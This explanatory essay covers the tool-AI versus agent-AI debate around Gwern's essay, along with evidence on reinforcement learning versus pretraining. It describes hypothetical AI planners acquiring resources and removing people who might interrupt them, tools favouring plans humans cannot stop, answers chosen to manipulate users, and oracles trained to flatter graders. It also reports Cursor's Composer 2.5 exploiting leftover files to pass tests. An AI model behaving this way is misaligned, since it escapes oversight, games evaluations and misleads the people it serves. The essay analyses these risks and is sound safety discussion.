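# Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" and the economic pressure on question-answering AI

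## Tool, oracle and agent AI, and the debate before the essay

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, usually known as Gwern. It responds to a proposal to make advanced artificial intelligence safe by building systems that only give information and leave every action to people. Gwern argued that such systems will lose out to systems that act, because acting makes an AI both cheaper to use and more intelligent. The "want" in the title is a figure of speech for the choices of users, firms and armies, which tend to favour systems that act.

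### The terms

A route planner and a self-driving car may use much the same software to find a way across town. The planner is a *tool AI*, which computes and displays information or recommendations and leaves every action to people. The car is an *agent AI*, which chooses and carries out actions itself to pursue a goal or reward. An *oracle AI* is a system, possibly a very intelligent one, whose only permitted output is answers to questions. Someone could ask it for a route, where the city should put its next bridge, or how to cure a disease. *Confinement* means restricting an AI system to answering questions, with no other way to affect the world. A driver who decides whether to take the planner's route is a *human in the loop*, a person who must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect.

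How a system learns is separate from what it may do, though the two get confused in this debate. *Supervised learning* trains a system on a fixed set of examples to predict the right output; a planner might learn travel times from a million recorded journeys. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn reward, as when a simulated car attempts the same junction thousands of times. *Active learning* lets the system choose which data to request next, such as a measurement from a street whose traffic it predicts badly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a large fixed collection. To make such a model act over many steps, engineers put a *scaffold* around it, which is ordinary software that feeds the model's outputs back to it and connects it to things like a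 web browser.

### Karnofsky's proposal

The version of the tool idea that Gwern attacked came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was assessing the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity that worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals compatible with human values. The record of his exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, runs from a phone call on 10 May 2011 to emails of 24 June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Gwern gives the date as July 2011, which is probably when Karnofsky circulated the record. Gwern also mistakenly dates Karnofsky's fuller essay, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, to May 2013. It appeared on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012, and the institute's staff had replied by that September.

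Google Maps was his model. It considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Nothing in the program tries to bring about a state of the world, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky then generalised this into two instruction sets that share their first step:

- **Tool:** (1) from a data set D, work out which action A scores highest on some parameter P; (2) show the user A, its likely consequences and the runners-up.
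- **Agent:** (1) the same calculation; (2) carry out A.

Karnofsky thought that in nearly all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows and choose whether the program displays the result or acts on it. He pointed to Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It answered aloud on television, but could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score for each. A tool might still misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but a user who could see the whole calculation would have a fair chance of catching the error.

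Karnofsky's proposal was stronger than locking a dangerous machine in a box, because his tool had no goals to restrain. He understood the institute's "oracle" to mean a system with goals of its own that people either restrain by force or design to want to be helpful. In an email to Tallinn of 18 May 2011, he sketched the tool in a few lines of mock code. It would turn the user's request into a scoring function, loop over all possible actions, predict each outcome from fixed data, and report the action with the best score. He said that only the prediction function would have to exceed what people and computers could already do.

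He also held that people should expect advanced AI to take the form of tools by default, and that anyone who expected agents should have to argue for it. He reasoned that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that software kept becoming better than people in new domains while remaining one. He also suspected, without being certain, that intelligence itself consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any. Makers of such a tool could inspect its reasoning and use it to test a proposed goal before giving that goal to an agent. In the emails he conceded that the tool would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

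Karnofsky anticipated two objections that matter for what came later. The first was that a system may need to gather data to score its options, and gathering data is an action. He answered that the tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more, with reasons, for people to approve. Over time, they could let it skip the approvals that had proved unnecessary. The second was that people would build agents anyway, to outrace rivals. He did not really dispute this, but replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against such people.

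Tallinn had pressed Karnofsky on this a year earlier. He wrote on 25 May 2011 that it would be trivial to add a main loop that queries the predictor and carries out whatever it recommends. If several groups each ran such a system, he argued, they would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to cut the time it spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky answered "probably though not definitely" to the claim about the loop. He agreed about the pressure but thought it hardly relevant, since the first owner of so powerful a tool would probably win outright. That reply depends on one group getting far ahead of the rest, so it doesn't answer Tallinn's worry if several groups stay close together.

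### The search inside the tool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, had already written that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky quoted the post but found this claim vague. Yudkowsky's fuller answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), criticized the mock code, particularly the line that loops over all possible actions.

No useful planner can check every option. Even Google Maps does not check every route; a designer would use a search method that looks at promising roads first, and on a large map might accept a route that is only guaranteed to be within some factor of the best. Search can be far harder than this even when prediction is perfect. Anyone can compute exactly what a given sequence of moves will do to a Rubik's Cube, yet by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce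 a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by working out new mathematics and writing new software. A planner must be able to do the same to beat humanity at such problems, which means that a powerful search is already running during step 1, before anyone has seen a recommendation. The recommendation then depends both on the user's goal and on which answers are easiest for that search to generate.

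Step 2 is also a problem because people can't check some plans by reading them. For example, the planner might name a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If the designers therefore require plans that people understand and accept, the system will be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

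Karnofsky replied in the comments with a narrower version, in which a fixed routine with no goal of its own prints the plan and answers questions about it. People then examine the output, adjust the program and carry out the plan by other means. He used AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as his test case. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's predictions come from a vast mixture of programs whose workings a human reader could not interpret, so a printout would not reveal what the plan would do to the world. They mainly disagreed about whether a fixed and simple display can make a very capable planner's output understandable. Yudkowsky showed that Karnofsky had assumed it can, but not that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and he left open that a planner of this sort might be the best design.

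Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took up both oracles and tools in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the forms he thought a very capable AI might take: oracles, genies, which carry out commands, sovereigns, which act on an open-ended mandate, and tools. He granted that oracles are comparatively easy to confine, and that people can check some answers cheaply, as with mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to verify. His objections, as Gwern summarises them, start from the fact that an oracle still has something to maximise:

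- Its concept of "staying inside the box" may shift as it learns more about the world.
- It may steer its users toward easy questions.
- It may find that the surest way to predict a thing is to control it.
- Even a perfectly behaved oracle would hand its operator immense power.

Bostrom was, if anything, more sceptical about tools. If a programmer specifies only what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution, a sophisticated search will plan its own work, including where to look first, what data to gather and how much computing power to use. In passages that Gwern quotes, Bostrom describes such a search finding a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing the people who might interrupt it. The software would then behave like an agent without anyone having intended it. He concluded that in such a case it would be better to build an agent from the start,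 so that the programmers can see which criteria determine its output.

The argument is weakest where it moves from finding a plan to executing it. A planner with fixed data and a fixed amount of memory has no means of executing the plan it finds. The danger arises only if the search process can already act in some way, even if only by starting jobs on other machines. In *Superintelligence 16*, the same reading group's session on tools, one participant was fairly sure that no agent would emerge inside a modern constraint solver, a general-purpose program that searches for solutions meeting stated conditions. That is reasonable for today's solvers, but Bostrom's claim concerned much more capable ones, and nobody in 2014 had one to inspect.

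### Armstrong's argument, and how competition differs

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, located the problem in the tool's recommendations rather than its search. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he observed that the best plan for any large goal will look like a long series of emails, payments and typed commands, so people must judge it by the tool's own summary. People can also stop a plan halfway if they dislike where it is going, so a tool that scores plans by their results will favour plans that people won't want to stop or won't be able to stop. He judged the tool only slightly safer than a free agent.

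Two years later, Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) focused on one part of this. When someone asks a tool how best to reach a goal with the resources at hand, the best plan uses those resources as effectively as possible. One of them is the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else its owner has. So for almost any goal, the top recommendation will be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the smarter the AI, the better that advice is. If a route planner clever enough to model its own abilities were asked how its owner could get to work fastest every morning, it would suggest being connected to the steering. The recommendation could also be less direct, such as a complicated scheme with the same side effect, or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

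Commenters objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop will stop. The reply was that the suggested plan could still be one that makes the tool an agent. A more damaging complaint was that the system in the argument is undefined. The argument's defender in the thread accepted that the real question was how far the toy case applies to real systems, and that answering it would be a much longer project.

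Armstrong's argument is easy to confuse with the argument from competition, since both end with a tool turned into an agent. His applies even to a single tool whose owner has no rivals, provided the tool can represent itself as a resource and the owner follows its advice. Competition requires neither condition. The owner of a simple planner that gives harmless recommendations may still let it control the car after noticing that a rival's cars drive themselves. A designer might block Armstrong's route by excluding from the list every plan that gives the AI a larger role, but no change to a tool's recommendations will stop its owner from replacing it with an agent.

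By 2016 Karnofsky had also changed his view. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published that year by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to run, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would be infeasible.

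Most of this debate had been about whether a tool would be safe. Whether people would keep using tools when agents were available had come up mainly in asides: Tallinn's email, Armstrong's remark that agents are more useful for complex plans, and Yudkowsky's observation that most software never asks anyone's permission. Cars adjust their fuel mix without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human advice is usually not worth the effort of getting it. Gwern centred his essay on whether people would keep using tools, though he described the economic half of his answer as the point commonly made. Gwern's *'AI safety' tag*, an index page on his website, dates the essay to 2016, but he kept revising it for years. The current text cites papers from 2022 and comments on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, so he added some of its examples after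 making the prediction.

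## Gwern's argument that agents win on cost and on intelligence

### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic half of the essay rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process while the rest stays as it was. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* grows, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), because the untouched part takes as long as it ever did.

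Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, of which the software needs 90 and a human reviewer needs 10. The table shows what happens when only the software improves.

| Software speed | Software (min) | Review (min) | Total (min) | Review's share | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 19 | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 92% | 12 times |

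At first, a firm that drops the reviewer gets about 11% more work done (Gwern rounds this to 10%). Once the software is a hundred times faster, dropping the reviewer multiplies the firm's output by twelve, even though the reviewer is no slower than before. Gwern infers that a firm might eventually replace the reviewer with an AI that is worse in most respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper.

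The calculation assumes that a person checks every case and that the software waits for each check. A firm can hire more reviewers to handle more cases per day, but this costs more and doesn't shorten the wait for any one answer. It can also check only a sample, but then most outputs take effect without review, which is most of what Gwern predicted.

His clearest case is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the program can make decisions at most twice as fast, and a rival without an overseer will trade first. The American firm Knight Capital collapsed after its trading software malfunctioned in 2012 and lost more than $400 million in under an hour. He finds this unsurprising, because no firm could employ enough overseers to catch such a fault in time and still make a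 profit.

Gwern also uses chess to argue that human involvement can add errors. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Gwern describes grandmasters of the late 1990s choosing most moves themselves and using the program to catch blunders. Within a few years, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, the person choosing the moves was a source of losses, as human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People retreated to preparing openings in advance. Chess is an unusually clear case, though, because everyone agrees on what winning is and thousands of games show who is right. Gwern also suggests that airline pilots may no longer improve safety, because human error now causes most accidents. That is weaker evidence, because a count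 of accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented.

People who rarely overrule a machine also get worse at judging when they should. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow GPS directions and lose the ability to notice bad ones. Eventually they introduce more errors than they correct, so their approval is a weak check on the machine.

### YouTube's recommender

The essay's commercial example is YouTube, which went from predicting which video a viewer would watch next to choosing recommendations with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. REINFORCE makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it, including reward from later in the session. In a May 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the project's lead author called this YouTube's biggest launch improvement in two years and explained, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The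 speaker was probably Minmin Chen, who lists a talk from that month on reinforcement learning for recommender systems.

YouTube's change to its recommendations is evidence that a system which optimises the consequences of its choices can earn more than one that predicts behaviour. The change did not remove a person, since nobody had been approving the recommendations one by one before it.

This kind of learning also doesn't require experimenting on live users. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which builds on work by Chen and colleagues, describes a recommender that learns only from recorded sessions produced by an older recommender. Those records are skewed towards what the older system tended to show, so the method weights each recorded choice by the new system's probability of making it divided by the old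 system's probability.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation that shows why this matters. The old system chose among ten items, worth 1 to 10 points, and showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. The learner settled on the middling items without the weights but found the best one with them. Weighting can't make up for missing data on items the old system never showed, however, and the intelligence argument starts from this limitation.

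### The superset proof

Gwern considered this argument the more important of the two. If agents were only quicker to use, a cautious government or firm might accept the delay in return for safety, but if agents are also better at working out the answers, it would have to accept worse answers as well.

Gwern starts with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can choose to take no action except communicating. So the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and it can do better where acting helps.

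Gwern attaches two conditions to this argument. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action is useless, and where action is useful it needs a long enough future for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. He also admits that a reader could accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools perform equally well.

The proof's conditions matter more than the word "trivial" suggests, because it concerns the best agent that could exist, while developers get whatever agent their data and computing power can train. A larger range of possible behaviour takes longer to search, and the agent may use up much of its training finding out that most actions are useless. Gwern concedes much of this elsewhere. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. He also says that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation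 to train, and that data which makes one part of a system more efficient may get used up training the extra flexibility of another. He replies that agents still end up ahead when training runs long enough, and that the gap will probably grow with hardware and datasets. That is a forecast about engineering, which needs evidence beyond the proof.

### Five levels of action

Most of the essay's second half presents that evidence, which comes from research on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern AI. Gwern groups the evidence by where the choice takes place.

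| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a computation | Which parts of the input to work on, how long to keep computing, what to look up in memory | A translation network returns to the important words of a sentence |
| In training | Which examples to learn from next, how large a correction to make after an error | Training concentrates on the examples the network finds hard |
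| In choosing data | Which new data to request | A program queries a search engine for the videos that will best train a classifier |
| In designing the network | The number and type of layers, and other settings | One network proposes designs for another |
| In the outside world | Experiments, moves and other interventions | A medical trial stops early once the result is clear |

Returning to the important parts of an input, as in the first row, is called *attention*, and it had already improved translation and image recognition. A network can also learn how long to compute. If training penalises only errors, the network will use as many steps as it can on every problem, so designers add a small penalty per step, and it learns to finish easy problems early.

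Gwern explains that all this helps because a learner gains almost nothing from most data. A classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog. Even an infinite supply of examples that it already predicts well would barely improve it, while one from an unfamiliar region of the data might change it a great deal.

It is less clear how much choice is needed. Gwern gives an example from queueing theory. If each arriving customer looks at two queues picked at random and joins the shorter, the longest waits fall sharply compared with joining one at random. Looking at three or more adds comparatively little. Gwern uses this example to show the power of choosing, but it also shows that a small amount of choice can bring most of the benefit.

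### Choosing the data

The neatest mathematical support for the intelligence argument comes from active learning. Suppose that every number between 0 and 1 has a hidden label, "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it, and a learner must find the threshold to within 0.001.

A learner that receives labels for randomly placed points needs on the order of 1,000 of them before neighbouring points are typically about 0.001 apart. A learner that chooses its points can start by asking for the label at 0.5. If the answer is "no", the threshold is higher and the learner asks about 0.75 next; if "yes", it asks about 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024. For an error of ε, choosing the points reduces the number of labels needed from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Gwern published his own illustration of the example, *Visualizing Active Learning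 Sample-Efficiency*.

The reduction in questions depends heavily on the problem. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), used the same threshold example and proved that the gain can vanish when the points lie in a plane instead of on a line. If 1,000 points lie around a circle, a straight line may separate a single "yes" point from the rest, or none. Each "no" then eliminates only the point asked about, so the learner may have to ask about all 1,000. If the line is instead drawn at random from all the possibilities, the expected number of questions drops back to the order of log *m* for *m* points. But Dasgupta also constructed problems in which even the average stays above *m*/8, or 125 questions for 1,000 points.

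Results on real data were similarly mixed when the essay appeared. Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* (2010), which Gwern cites for the theory, compared the two approaches on sorting online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, a program that chose its own examples reached 81% accuracy, against 73% for one given random examples. The gain was much larger for a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of choosing experiments at random and a third of the cost of always running the cheapest one. Settles also reported failures, including standard methods that did much worse than random selection when they requested labels in batches, and warned that journals may favour successes. He thought the evidence was positive overall, and it seems to be, but the exponential saving applies to a noiseless problem in one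 dimension.

In the sorting task, and in most active learning of that period, the program picks a question and a person answers it, so a human is already in the loop. Karnofsky had allowed for this when he said that a tool could recommend collecting more data for people to approve. A tool can therefore get much of the benefit of choosing data, with some delay. Ten questions take a person only a few minutes. When learning takes millions of trials, no person could approve each one, and the argument about intelligence again becomes an argument about speed.

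### Exploration and AlphaGo

An agent that learns by trial encounters situations that a fixed dataset leaves out. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their behaviour contain few examples of recovering from them. Gwern's example is the ladder in Go, a chasing sequence that good players don't play out when it is bound to fail. A program trained only on human games may never have seen a hopeless ladder and can respond absurdly when an opponent starts one. A mistake then takes the program further from its data, which makes the next mistake more likely.

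Random data doesn't solve this. Suppose a robot arm must make ten movements in a row to grip an object, with ten options for each, and only one sequence works. There are ten billion sequences, so a million random attempts have about one chance in 10,000 of including a success. A learner that can see its first three movements brought the hand closer will keep those and vary the rest.

That advantage disappears if nothing signals partial progress, because the agent is then guessing too. Gwern acknowledges this, giving the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game whose rewards are so rare that an agent exploring by occasional random moves has practically no advantage over a non-agent.

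Gwern's main historical case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games through supervised learning. It then played against itself, which Gwern says raised it from professional to superhuman strength because it could try positions and tactics that no human game contained.

The case supports the claim that learning by trial can surpass learning from records, but it is weaker evidence that confinement makes a system less intelligent. Gwern lists AlphaGo under actions in environments that are not purely virtual, yet a program can play Go against itself entirely inside a computer. Its designers could also run the finished program as a tool that displays a recommended move and lets a person place the stone, as advanced-chess players did with their programs. A system can therefore learn by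 acting in a simulation and afterwards only answer questions. To show that confinement itself makes a system less intelligent, Gwern needs cases in which the useful trials can take place only in the real world, or in which the system must act while working on the answer.

### Google Maps as a "secret agent"

Gwern argues that even Karnofsky's model example of a tool, Google Maps, was already acting on the world. Google Maps displays routes so that people will drive them. When many drivers follow the same advice, traffic shifts and can fill side streets. Their phones report the new conditions to Google, which uses them in its next recommendations. Google also presumably runs constant experiments, showing users different versions of the product and keeping the ones that increase use. This system has a goal (maximising site traffic and advertising revenue), a set of actions and feedback on the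 results, so Gwern calls it a "secret agent" with a hidden and highly opaque reward.

This is a good objection to Karnofsky's statement that Google Maps has no single parameter it is trying to maximise. His statement is true of the calculation that ranks routes, but probably false of the product. However, the agent described here consists of software, Google's staff and millions of drivers. The route-finding program itself doesn't need to contain a plan to influence anyone, and drivers can still ignore its suggestions, so it is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition.

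The example does show that limiting a program's output to information does not limit its effects, at least when many people follow its advice without checking it. It also describes how a tool could come to manipulate people even though no one has given it permission to act. If a company keeps whichever version makes people return most often, it will keep a misleading version if that one performs best, whether or not any engineer notices why it worked.

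### What counts as an action

The most common complaint about the intelligence argument is that Gwern uses "action" too broadly. One forum commenter, who works in high-frequency trading, mostly accepted the economic argument and agreed that limiting AI to advice is too restrictive. But he thought many systems could fall between only advising and full autonomy, and that a fully autonomous system could still be far from pursuing a single goal across the whole world. He said trading programs are among the most autonomous in use, yet their owners tightly limit what they can do. He didn't think choosing training examples or adjusting a network's settings was dangerous, and he thought nearly all the essay's examples were of this kind. Another participant replied that trading may be a special case, since it is much harder to write down adequate limits for a job like managing people.

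Gwern argues that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. There are only layers, from the innermost calculation to the farthest parts of the outside world, and a system can do more with each layer it can model and control. A developer who has benefited from letting a system choose its training data has the same reason to let it search the web for more data, and then to let it run experiments.

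The evidence favors the commenter. Attention is the clearest example. A network with attention can learn entirely from a fixed dataset and do nothing except display predictions, so the success of attention improved tools as much as agents. The same applies to automatic tuning of the learning rate, which is the size of the correction after each error. Gains at these inner levels don't show that a system also needs to send emails or place orders to think well. An engineer can also draw a line on a gradual scale, for example by letting a program choose its own training examples while denying it a network connection.

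Gwern's layers are more persuasive as a description of incentives. They suggest that wherever a developer draws the line, moving it outwards will often bring some gain. The size of each gain is an empirical question, and the queue example shows that the next layer may not be worth as much as the last.

### His concessions

Gwern expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. He grants that regulation, unusual circumstances, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once (such as an enemy hacking an entire fleet of drones) "may slow or stop" their adoption, but he adds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. "Stop" is a large concession, because it means he is predicting that keeping tools will take continual effort, rather than that tools will lose.

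Rare disasters limit the economic argument in particular, because Amdahl's law measures time, not losses. Suppose skipping human review saves a firm $20 per case, but in one case out of 100,000 a reviewer would have caught a $5 million error. The expected loss from skipping review is then $50 per case, so the firm should keep its reviewers. But if it handles 10,000 cases a year, such an error will occur only about once a decade. Until then, a rival that dismissed its reviewers will report higher profits every year, and if the eventual loss falls on customers or the public, the rival may never pay for it. Competition won't preserve human review in that situation, but regulation can, by making the firm bear the loss or by requiring the review.

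## Do systems that act give better answers than systems that only predict?

### The intelligence forklift

Language models are an obvious difficulty for Gwern's claim that acting makes an AI more intelligent, because they learn most of what they know by predicting existing text. The computer scientist Boaz Barak built a reply on this in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). He observed that a person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no plans of its own. A pretrained model could likewise add its intelligence to that of the person or program using it.

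In a comment addressed to Gwern under the post, Barak disputed that acting is the main source of agents' intelligence, though not that agents are useful or that people will build them. He argued that intelligence grows with the computation spent on training, and that prediction can use an enormous amount of it because every fragment of text gives the model an immediate correction. An agent, he said, has to act and then wait for a reward, and nobody could train a model for 3.6 trillion steps that way. (The figure presumably counts fragments of text, since developers process many of them in each step.) Barak estimated that pretraining took 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and that a light "adapter" turned the result into a chatbot.

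In his example, a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would earn nothing without permission to trade, but it would still have just as much knowledge of companies and markets. If most agents are like this, people will prefer them, as Gwern says, but he is wrong about what makes them intelligent.

That wouldn't make tools any more stable. A commenter argued, much as Tallinn had, that competition pushes people to turn a strong predictor into an agent. Barak had already allowed for agents built on predictors. He inferred that many agents with competing goals could use the same underlying model, which makes a single dominant agent less likely but is not necessarily safer.

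The 99.9% figure also measures the share of training resources used for pretraining, not how much pretraining contributed. A final stage of training could matter a great deal even if it used few resources, and that stage no longer always uses so few.

### Where the computation goes now

Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the training cost of o1 and o3, OpenAI's first models to write out long reasoning before answering, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). But it had a large effect. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. For 18 months, its gains came from reinforcement learning and other *post-training* (everything done after pretraining). GPT-5 probably took less total computation to train than GPT-4.5 but still beat it at coding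 and search, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains. So the kind of training matters as well as the amount of computation.

The most lopsided example is Composer 2.5, a programming model that the software company Cursor released in May 2026 and built from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (Creeta) reports, based on Cursor's launch graphic, that about 85% of the total computation went into Cursor's own training. That includes further pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Composer is also a specialist product, so its proportions may not hold for general models. But 99.9% is clearly no longer a safe assumption. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier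 is getting too expensive for many groups, much as pretraining was at the start of 2023.

Reinforcement learning still starts from a pretrained model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, which covers the previous version, reports that a model that made fewer prediction errors after pretraining also performed better after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides fixed budgets between the two stages. For a tiny model with 20 million adjustable numbers, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Larger models gained little from more reinforcement learning when they had 16 tries at each problem, and more pretraining could help them more. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement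 learning first rises with the budget and then falls.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale?* that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. In OpenAI's published charts for o1 on a mathematics contest, using 100 times more computation on each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the score rose about half as much, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation per answer. Other estimates equate 1,000 times more computation per answer with 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord therefore concludes that a step of that size would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

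Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, that there are few data points, and that a better algorithm more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. Ord's figure of a million is best read as a rough estimate for an early method.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, partly because a model may write thousands of words before it receives a single mark, right or wrong. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra saw an advantage in this on Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese write-up, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he argued that a model copying worked solutions spends effort on incidental wording, whereas the single mark carries the information that matters. He also said that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning, between pretraining and reinforcement learning,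 brings a model about 80% of the way to its final performance. This stage is prediction on fixed data, which supports Barak's view. However, if models that had learned by trial wrote the examples, some of the gain comes from acting.

### Adding abilities or drawing them out

A model might also do better after reinforcement learning without learning anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem. Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A on 5% of tries and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of tries and never solves B. With one try per problem, its average score rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the pretrained model will almost certainly solve both at least once, while the trained model will solve only A.

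Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one try, but the pretrained models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems from another test, and the pretrained model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

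A person who wants one answer will still prefer the trained model, because a correct solution among 256 attempts is of little use without a way to recognise it. These experiments also didn't test much action, since the models wrote an answer and received a mark. Yue and colleagues suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to them more directly, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretrained limits when the tasks follow a curriculum, an order chosen to help it learn.

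Epoch AI also holds that reinforcement learning lets models do some long tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of computation per answer, largely because the newer models can use much longer outputs productively. This can be consistent with Yue's result, because training that only makes existing skills more reliable can make a practically impossible task feasible. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about once in 28,000 attempts. At 99.5% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time. The distinction between adding abilities and drawing them out therefore matters less as tasks get longer.

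### Acting while answering

A more direct test of Gwern's claim is to give one model the same questions with and without tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. Tools will almost certainly help with some questions. For example, a model whose training data ends in spring can't know who won an election that autumn unless it looks up the result. The harder cases are those where the model must decide what to find out and when it has found out enough.

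*NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 11 language models on 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. Each task changes a known law so that the model can't just recall it. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model runs simulated experiments to work out the altered law. Adding a code interpreter could make the more capable models do worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a poorer formula. A likely reason is that code makes it easy to fit a formula to the few measurements they have, so another experiment seems less worthwhile.

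Both versions of the test let the models experiment, so the result doesn't favour systems that only predict. But it is evidence against the assumption that every additional way of acting improves the answer. The best possible agent would ignore a tool that made its answers worse, as Gwern assumes in his superset proof, but these models didn't. Newer models may be better at judging when to keep experimenting.

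A model can also use tools to find information that its developers never meant it to have. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training task in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and Composer must rebuild it so that the tests pass. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature (name and inputs) of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. A system that could only read the question would have had to infer or guess these details. Acting gave Composer better answers by the standard of the tests, but it made the tests a less reliable measure of how well Composer could program.

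Many useful tool calls require little freedom to act. A search or a calculation returns information and changes almost nothing outside the system, so ordinary software could make the request for a model that only predicts. Gwern's argument is stronger when the needed information doesn't exist yet and someone has to run an experiment to get it.

### Answer-only systems that learn from reward

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train an oracle too, by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a person, an automatic test or another model. Suppose investors grade an oracle's forecasts about companies before anyone knows the outcomes, and they give optimistic forecasts higher marks. Training will then make the forecasts more optimistic, whether or not that makes them more accurate.

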